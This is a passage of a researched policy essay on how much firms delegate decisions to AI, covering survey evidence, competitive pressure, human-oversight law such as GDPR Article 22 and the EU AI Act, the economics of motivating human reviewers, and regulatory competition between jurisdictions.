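Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any of their "business functions" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). A firm should answer yes whether its software approves loans or one employee uses a chatbot to draft advertisements. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six recent surveys, according to Willison. The Bureau has since reworded the question to comply with an executive order, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the change may affect later answers.

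The Bureau came closer to measuring delegation with a longer set of questions, asked between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses replied, roughly 10% of those it contacted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced some tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. These answers still do not count delegated decisions. A firm that replaces typists with transcription software has delegated very little, while a firm whose staff approve whatever the AI recommends may say that AI only helps them.

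Private surveys ask about autonomy more directly, but their results vary enormously:

- Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, reports that only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run their core processes autonomously.
- PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesaler surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act.
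- EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41% of 1,754 business and government leaders said agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.
- Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

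Much of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions. A company that lets an agent approve small refunds can count toward EY's 41% even if it wouldn't trust the agent to run a core process. The figures also don't measure how many decisions each firm delegates, so a firm that delegates one refund in a thousand counts the same as a firm that delegates them all.

Surveys can also miss delegation. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who picks from a shortlist that AI drew up. The recruiter makes the final choice, and would say so in a survey. But if the system cut 400 applicants to ten, it rejected 390 people the recruiter never considered.

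*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers a more specific decision, whether a firm lets changes to its software go live without human approval. Among firms with autonomous agents, 32% allowed this for some low-risk agents or changes in August 2026. Another 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. Of the firms that test AI before releasing it, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

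That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that firms keep checks when mistakes cost them money, but the evidence is weak. August's 140 respondents volunteered and were not the same people as in July, and Plumb notes that the data do not show why the answers changed.

### What people let agents do

Companies that supply AI agents can see how customers use them, which is more informative than what executives say. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines almost a million actions, such as running code or sending a message, by agents that use its Claude models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

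People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic says this is because approving each step becomes tedious when there are many steps. People may therefore oversee AI least on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot afterwards.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent, where users must approve each action by default. New users switched off this requirement in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the product 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they watch the work and step in when necessary. In the four steps described earlier, they are moving from approving decisions to objecting to some.

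Competition between firms does not obviously explain this shift, because users would get tired of pressing a button, or learn that the agent is usually right, even without competitors. Their habits may also be a poor guide to insurers or hospitals, since software engineering made up nearly half of the actions in the wider sample, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change.

The design of a product affects delegation too. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) scored from 1 to 5 how much the model decided for itself. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than Anthropic's chat and office products. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same tasks. To produce a blog post, they typically had 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products but gave Claude Code a single instruction. A gap remained when the products ran on the same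 model, so a supplier's choice of defaults may change how much people delegate even when its AI is no better.

Claude did the classifying in both studies, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. The data end in the first half of 2026, before the release of much stronger models.

### Small gains so far, and large expectations

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

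Even if a firm had to remove human oversight to get the 1.4% average gain that executives forecast, a rival that kept its reviewers would face a small cost disadvantage, which a good reputation might offset. But the forecasts differ widely between industries, and executives made them before this year's rapid progress in AI.

Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports Census figures in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had decreased it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI more widely perform better commercially. But successful firms can also afford more AI, so the link does not show which came first.

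Firms keep adopting AI even though most have gained little, partly because they fear falling behind. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said this risk led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, though only 37% thought it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow". In the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, executives cut jobs in anticipation of AI far more often than because of AI already in use. Firms may therefore follow one another before anyone has shown that the leader gained anything. This is still competitive pressure, but unlike the pressure in a true prisoner's dilemma, it could weaken if firms saw evidence that the gains are small.

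Firms' stated reasons for using AI warrant some caution. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the reasons early adopters gave with what later happened in their industries, and the two did not consistently match, according to TechInformed.

Firms report mixed effects from controls on AI. EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports that 75% of 1,667 executives said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI. Yet EY (2026) found that organisations with connected controls over their agents were more likely to report greater savings. Well-run firms may be better at both controlling agents and saving money, and EY sells advice on the subject. Still, a firm that can quickly detect and reverse an agent's mistakes can safely delegate more, so some kinds of oversight may help it compete.

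### Two older markets: fuel and shares

Some petrol stations in Germany let software set their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied their profit margins in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. According to a summary by Normann and colleagues, in places with two competing stations, margins were significantly higher when both used an algorithm, but similar to those under human pricing when only one did.

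On that evidence, a station that adopted the software alone gained little and put little pressure on its rival to follow. If both adopted it, both gained at drivers' expense. An agreement between the stations to keep people setting prices would have protected drivers, but the stations had no reason to make one.

In share trading, by contrast, competition raised the speed traders needed but did not eliminate the profit. High-frequency traders use software that buys and sells far faster than a person can react. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two products that track the same index of US shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price moved in one city, the first trader to reach the other could still deal at the old price. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity shortened from 97 thousandths of a second to seven,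 while the profit on each stayed about the same.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Their records included failed orders, so they could see who lost as well as who won. Traders raced about once a minute in the shares of each of the largest British companies, and the most common race length was between five and ten millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They cost investors roughly 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, or about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

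A trading firm that had a person approve each order would lose all of these races. A better reputation would not help, because the exchange fills whichever order arrives first. The firm would also lose money on its own standing offers, since faster traders would accept them before it could withdraw them. People kept some oversight by setting limits in advance and switching the system off when something went wrong, but they could no longer judge individual trades.

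Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once. Traders would compete on price, and being a millionth of a second faster would almost never matter. The proposal shows that whoever runs a market can sometimes remove the reward for speed without policing each firm. It would not return trading decisions to people, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a human to decide.

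### When rivals have to follow

None of these studies measures how many customers a firm loses by keeping people in charge of AI decisions. We therefore have to judge the pressure on rival firms to delegate from how much those people cost and how much the delay they add matters, and both vary widely between kinds of work.

The cost of keeping a person to check the AI depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the job. In the invented insurance example, most of the saving came while a handler still decided every claim, and removing the final quick check saved little more. A robotaxi's safety driver, by contrast, has to sit in the car for the whole trip, so the company pays full wages until it removes the driver. A robotaxi company that kept its safety drivers could hardly match the fares of one that didn't.

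Programming may be moving from the first kind of work towards the second. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a series of steps and let firms hand several neighbouring steps to AI as an unbroken chain. They find that the gains do not rise in proportion to AI quality. A simple calculation suggests why. If AI gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time, so somebody has to check along the way. At 99% per step, it gets all ten right 90% of the time, and a firm may prefer to check only the finished product. A modest improvement in AI can thus make it much more expensive to keep people involved between steps. Surveys that found small gains from earlier models would not have captured this effect.

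Delay matters most where the first to respond gets the business. That is true of share trading and perhaps of online advertising, but seldom of a medical diagnosis or a mortgage, where customers already expect to wait hours or days. Speed could become important in more markets if customers also delegate to AI. EY found in a separate consumer survey that 10% already let AI agents buy products for them. An agent that compares 50 shops in a few seconds could buy from another shop before a manager approves a discount.

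Competition is therefore strong enough to force firms to delegate in some markets, but the evidence does not show this for most business decisions. The evidence is weak for decisions such as refusing an insurance claim or rejecting a job applicant, where a short human check costs little and a few minutes' delay rarely loses a customer. A firm that drops the check in those cases mostly does so because other people bear the consequences of its mistakes.

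## Do rules requiring human oversight change what firms do?

A firm that would drop a human check because its mistakes harm other people rather than the firm may keep the check if the law requires it. But it is much easier to require a person to take part in a decision than to require them to think about it. The evidence on how firms respond is patchy, but it suggests that many comply only on paper or decide that the rule does not apply to them. It also suggests that oversight rules have more effect when a court or inspector examines what the reviewers do.

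### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

The broadest rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Helbing, in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, describes the article as a prohibition in principle.

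A firm may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, explain their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often permits the second of the four steps described earlier, in which the AI's decision stands unless someone objects.

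A firm can try to avoid the article by adding a person to the process, because the decision is then no longer "solely" automated. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance they finalised in 2018. They said that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Token human review remains tempting because it is cheap. Suppose an insurer's system refuses claims, and one in ten refused claimants asks for a person to review the decision. If each review takes a handler 30 minutes at $1 a minute, real review costs the insurer an average of $3 per refusal. Having a handler click "confirm" on every refusal, at five seconds a click, costs about 8 cents per refusal. The click does nothing for claimants, but it lets the insurer say that a person made the decision.

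### When one firm scores and another decides

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court considered a different way around the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

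The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone was considered to have made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The EU court closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of the facts, in which a poor score nearly always led to a refusal.

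The ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to call its product "decision support". A company that scores job applicants for employers could itself be making automated decisions, even if a recruiter formally rejects each applicant. But the court did not define "strongly". If recruiters follow the score 99% of the time, the ruling very probably applies. It is unclear whether it applies at 70%, and outsiders will rarely know the percentage.

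### What the AI Act asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act applies to fewer systems than Article 22 of the GDPR but describes the human reviewer in more detail. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people are creditworthy. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties, so there is no compliance record yet.

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence,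 training and authority.

These duties mostly concern what reviewers are able to do. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A bank could train its staff and give them a working override button, but review would still be nominal if nobody used it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer sets the reviewer's workload, which could be 200 files a day.

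The provider is also the first to judge whether its system is high-risk. A system on the Act's list can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must record its reasons. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, which excludes much hiring and credit software.

Insurers may not need the exemption for most claims systems, because these seem to fall outside the Act's oversight duties. The Act's list includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, but it does not mention AI that private insurers use to decide claims. Article 22 can still apply to these systems.

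### Britain's position on autonomous agents

British regulators are applying existing law to AI agents. On 30 October 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of the competition, financial services, data protection and communications regulators, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). This joint statement covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual users. The forum's earlier paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, took the position that an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law stays the same however autonomous its agent is, according to A&O Shearman's *DRCF paper on the future of agentic AI*. The financial regulator gave firms a similar reminder in November, and it referred to senior managers as well as the business, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI*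 (2026).

A shop therefore cannot blame its agent for wrongly denying a refund. The DRCF paper also warns that customers may struggle to contest such a decision if they cannot see how the agent reached it, and that this lack of transparency could itself put the shop in breach of consumer, contract or data protection law.

This principle removes an excuse, but firms must still work out how much oversight they need, and regulators must still find out when a firm has too little. Regulators depend partly on firms to tell them what is coming. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what it expects of firms that bring personal agents to market. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the DRCF's complaint that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open".

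### What employers did in New York

The best compliance figures are for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires transparency rather than human review. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

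The rest may not have broken the law, since some may not use such tools and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers the tools they do use. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several is therefore exempt. The study calls the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

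The published audits may not be typical. They compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75, below the usual warning level of 0.8 given in *Local Law 144 statistics*. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

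New York State's Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The December 2025 audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

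Local Law 144 is more likely to be weakened by employers not expecting New York City to find them, or to fine them if it does, than by fines that are too small. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) puts the penalty at $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At $500 a day, a year's violation would cost $182,500. If all 17 potential problems were real and the city detected one in 17, an employer would face an average penalty of about $10,700, assuming the city fined every offender it caught for the full year. That could be enough to make an employer buy an audit. The city has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

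### Reviewers who change almost nothing

Rules requiring human review are harder to enforce than rules requiring a posted audit, because an inspector can check from a desk whether an employer has posted an audit but has to find out what a reviewer did.

Several drivers went to the Dutch courts after Uber closed their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the software's findings, and a district court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found the human involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, which entitled the drivers to information about how Uber had made them. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the district court found in 2021 that a system that automatically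 deducted money from drivers' earnings fell under Article 22 of the GDPR.

These rulings show that a court can examine whether the person who signed off on a decision actually reviewed it. But establishing this for a handful of drivers took more than two years and a union's support. Most people who lose an account or a loan will not go to court to find out how carefully someone read their file.

Health insurance provides the clearest documented case of nominal review. In 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a large US health insurer, that compared the tests and procedures in each claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. The system flagged mismatches, and Cigna's doctors signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

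Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna kept doctors in the process, but they approved refusals too quickly to have read the patients' files. Cigna replied that its software handled routine, inexpensive items and that reviews took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. Patients could still be left with the bill. The software did only simple matching, so firms can turn human review into a formality without advanced AI.

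### Why real review gets more expensive as AI improves

Some firms want meaningful human review but struggle to get it. Bastani and Cachon attribute this difficulty to how firms reward reviewers.

Suppose checking a case takes $2 worth of a reviewer's effort, a careful check always finds an error if there is one, and the firm pays the reviewer only for errors caught. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the reviewer has to check 20 cases on average to find one error, so the reward per error must be at least $40 for checking to be worth the effort. If the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the reviewer has to check 1,000 on average, and the reward must be at least $2,000.

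If an AI errs in one case in 1,000, paying a reviewer $2,000 for each error caught averages only $2 per case, which many firms could afford. But the firm has to be able to recognise each genuine catch. If it learns only whether the final decision was right, it has to pay for right decisions, and a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time. Checking raises the chance of being paid by only 0.1 percentage points, so to make $2 of effort worthwhile, the firm must pay $2,000 for every right decision, which means on nearly every case. It could instead fine the reviewer $2,000 for each mistake, but few people would accept such a job.

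A firm may therefore give up a worthwhile check. If an error does $10,000 of harm and the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, a check takes $2 of effort and prevents $10 of harm on average, but no firm would pay $2,000 per case to prevent $10 of harm. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* says firms may instead limit or delay their use of advanced AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures. A law that requires a human reviewer forbids the last option, so the cheapest way to comply may be to keep the reviewer but stop paying them to check carefully.

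Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem arises under any scheme that bases pay only on accuracy, not just those that pay a fixed amount per decision. This includes bonuses for a high overall score and random spot checks. But more elaborate schemes might reduce the cost. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, the minimum payment in their proof rises 50-fold for simple schemes but only about 2.3-fold for the most general ones, if reviewers don't mind risk. The true cost could be well above that minimum.

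Experiments partly support this account of how reviewers behave. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes a study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right only 75% of the time were more alert and critical. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that effort also depends on how good workers *think* the AI is, so a better system does not always improve joint decisions.

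*Man and machine* (2026), by contrast, reviews studies of judges who receive algorithmic risk assessments and finds no evidence that they rely on them too much. The first field trial to assign such a tool at random, with a sample of 1,891, found no effect on its main outcomes. In another study, the recommendations' influence declined over time. Judges are free to disagree with the software, whereas a claims handler may have a daily target and a manager who questions slow cases. Working conditions therefore seem likely to affect how carefully people review the software's advice, and a regulator can inspect those conditions. However, judges who ignore the advice do not necessarily make better decisions.

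### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose that firms insert wrong AI outputs and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If an insurer plants an error in 2% of cases and pays $100 for each one caught, a reviewer who checks carefully earns an average of $2 per case, even if the AI never makes a mistake. The insurer knows the right answer to the planted cases, so it can verify each catch. Before a decision reached a claimant, the insurer would have to correct any planted error the reviewer missed.

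Reviewers must not be able to spot the planted errors without reviewing the output properly. The researchers suggest altering the AI's output or reusing real mistakes that staff corrected in the past. Old mistakes look natural, but a firm needs enough of them. They may also prepare reviewers poorly for a new model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

Yin and colleagues tested the idea on AI-assisted labelling of an opinion survey and a set of protein data. Their method, which also chooses which examples to send to people, cost about 80% less on the survey and 70% less on the protein data for the same statistical precision. But the labellers were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as the theory assumes, so the results do not show that real reviewers would respond this way. Airports have long used a similar technique, inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage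 screeners examine.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment on bonuses for people who work with AI. People and AI together produced better results when the bonuses depended on how much human judgement was likely to add, but the work was more mentally demanding and participants completed fewer tasks. A firm that pays such bonuses may therefore process fewer cases than a rival that does not, even if the bonuses are affordable.

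A firm can also have its reviewers check only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases, but 90% of its errors fall within a recognisable 2% of cases. The error rate within that group is 4.5%, so the reward for a caught error falls from $2,000 to about $44. The other 10% of errors would go unchecked, which could be unacceptable if they are the most harmful ones.

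### Auditing the reviewers

Regulators could also look at how often reviewers overrule the AI, which works well when the AI makes many mistakes. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who approves 1,000 in a row is almost certainly not checking them. But if the error rate is 0.1%, even a perfectly careful reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to overrule in 1,000 cases. An auditor would need to see about 3,000 cases without an overruling before that was strong evidence that the reviewer wasn't really checking. Planting errors in 2% of cases would reduce that number to about 150.

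A minimum override rate would be a bad rule, since reviewers could meet it by overturning correct decisions. Records of how long reviewers spend on each case are harder to explain away, as the Cigna figures show. A regulator also has good reason to look more closely if reviewers overrule very few refusals but most patients who appeal succeed, as they did in the Medicare Advantage figures.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that auditors examine a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. It also recommends that reviewers give reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, that their training include cases the AI got wrong, and that overruling the AI not harm their careers.

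Its most demanding suggestion is that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. This prevents them from copying it, but it also gives up most of the time saved. In the invented insurance example, the handler would again need 30 minutes per claim. A regulator could require this for one claim in twenty, at an average cost of $1.50 per claim, and compare the handlers' answers with the AI's. The comparison would show how often they disagree, though someone would still have to work out who was right.

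### Making the firm pay for the result

Outcome liability makes the firm pay for a wrong decision whether or not a person approved it. The firm can then choose the cheapest method that prevents errors, which might be better software, planted mistakes that test reviewers, or a second system that checks the first. But if an insurer can escape liability by showing that a doctor signed the refusal, the law rewards nominal review like Cigna's.

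Liability gives a firm a reason to solve the problem Bastani and Cachon identified, but it does not make reviewers easier to motivate. The case for liability rests more on reasoning about incentives than on evidence that it has led firms to review decisions properly. Regulators could uncover some of the wrong refusals that claimants never notice by sending insurers realistic test claims they ought to pay and counting the refusals.

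## Do lenient jurisdictions weaken the rules of strict ones?

A government that makes insurers pay for wrongful refusals, or prove that their reviewers read the files, has to consider whether insurers will go elsewhere. If they can, other governments have a reason to offer them weaker rules. But strict rules can also spread, because a firm that wants to sell in a large market may find it simplest to follow that market's rules everywhere. Both have happened in other fields, and the short record on AI has examples of both.

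### The Delaware effect

A race to the bottom starts when firms can choose which government's law applies to them, because a lax government can then attract their fees, taxes or jobs. US company law closely fits this pattern. A company registered in Delaware follows Delaware's rules on how managers must treat shareholders, even if all its offices are in Texas, and switching to another state's law takes only paperwork. New Jersey started this competition among states, and when it tightened its law in 1913, companies re-registered in Delaware.

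Most rules on automated decisions, such as California's limits on health insurers, depend on where the customer lives rather than where the firm is based. US credit cards show why this matters. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a national bank could charge customers in other states whatever interest rate its home state allowed. South Dakota soon removed its limit on interest rates, Citibank moved its credit card business there, and Delaware passed a similar law in 1981. Limits in other states then protected far fewer cardholders. If a law let insurers apply their home state's AI rules to customers across the country, states could compete for insurers in the same way by loosening their requirements for human review.

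### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel described the upward mechanism in *Trading Up* (1995) and called it the California effect. Congress allowed California to set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and later let other states adopt California's limits. Carmakers would not give up such a large market, so they built cleaner cars. They then had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere, and in 1990 Congress brought the national standards closer to California's.

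The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the EU in a 2012 article and then in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). In the *de facto* version, firms follow EU rules worldwide because following one standard is cheaper than following several. In the *de jure* version, other governments copy the rules, sometimes because firms that already comply want their local rivals to bear the same costs. Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect, and rules on decisions delegated to AI meet some of them better than others.

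| Bradford's condition | Do rules on delegated decisions meet it? |
|---|---|
| The market is too large to abandon | Yes, for most global firms |
| The regulator has the skill and power to enforce | Partly, since EU countries have been slow to set up AI authorities |
| The government is willing to adopt strict rules | Yes in 2024, less clearly since |
| The people or activities covered cannot easily move | Yes, if the rule follows the customer or job applicant |
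| Firms find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere | Often not, because a firm can give human review only to some customers |

The last condition is the main weakness. Suppose a lender decides a million applications a year, 200,000 of them from a strict country, and a human check costs $2. Checking only those 200,000 costs $400,000, while checking them all costs $2 million. The lender will check everyone only if running two procedures costs more than $1.6 million a year. Since it already knows where each applicant lives, it can probably send only the strict country's applications to reviewers for much less than that.

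A rule about software design is more likely to spread to other countries. If the strict country requires the system to record its reasons for each refusal, the lender might pay $1 million to build that feature and almost nothing to use it elsewhere. Removing the feature for other countries would leave the lender with two versions to maintain. We should therefore expect the EU's demands on companies that build AI systems to spread further than its demands on companies that use them. For example, a lender in Brazil may get software that lets staff override its decisions, but not employ anyone to do so.

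In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's ideas to the proposed AI Act. They tentatively concluded that both versions of the effect were likely for parts of the law. They thought the de facto version was particularly likely among large US technology companies whose products the Act would class as high-risk. That conclusion mostly concerns how companies design products, so it gives little reason to expect a bank outside Europe to hire reviewers.

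### What happened with taxes and pollution

Governments compete over corporate tax. The average rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32% in 2000 to under 24% by 2020. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, studied 21 countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that governments responded to one another's rates, but only where companies could move capital freely across borders.

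Much of what firms move to tax havens is profit on paper. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015. A firm can shift profits without moving a factory, for example by having a subsidiary in a haven own its patents.

Environmental rules have had weaker effects. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of the research, found that strict rules can cause a country to lose some trade, jobs and new plants, especially in heavily polluting industries, but that other factors have much more influence on where firms locate. One reason is that many of the dirtiest industries, such as cement, are expensive to move.

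Governments can also compete by enforcing a law weakly without changing its text. Konisky (2007) found that US states adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution laws in response to the states they competed with for investment. They did so even when rivals had not become more lenient, which a pure race to the bottom would not predict.

A firm can run its decision-making software in any country, much as it can shift profits on paper, but the person applying for a loan or a job stays put. A race to the bottom on AI rules is therefore most likely where the law depends on the firm's location, or where a government that wants to keep its firms happy can enforce the rules less.

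### Europe postpones its rules

The largest retreat so far is the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), members approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council, which represents national governments, approved it later that month. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start.

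The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The human oversight duties are still in the Act. But under a grace period, a company that sells a hiring system before December 2027 can generally go on selling the same model without meeting the new duties, even after that date, until it significantly changes the design.

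Some changes are permanent. The original Act required firms to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Firms now must take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The law also moves AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to separate machine safety rules.

The same law tightens one part of the Act by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. A general rush to deregulate would not explain this ban.

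According to the regulation, the rules were delayed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the law. This made compliance more expensive than expected. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks the missing authorities mattered more. Companies can show compliance without the standards, which are voluntary, but the law cannot work without anyone to enforce it. On this account, member states were to blame for much of the delay.

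Politicians preferred to talk about competitiveness. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The statement traces the reform to Draghi's report and to a 2024 declaration in which EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". Jean-Monnet-Saar, a legal commentary site, notes that this broad case for less regulation doesn't match the amendments, which are very technical and grew out of complaints that companies and others had raised in workshops.

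The reform pleased few people. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, cites Politico interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow and complicated. The employers' group BusinessEurope complained that efforts to cut burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of detailed talks. In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and other groups object that people will go longer without protection at work and in public services. They warn that companies can now treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

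The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU failed to fix the AI Act's real problems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because companies still face unfinished standards and too few bodies qualified to assess their products. She also argues that confusing rules favour firms with enough money and lawyers to navigate them, so a delay could hurt the small European companies it was supposed to help.

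### Was foreign competition the cause?

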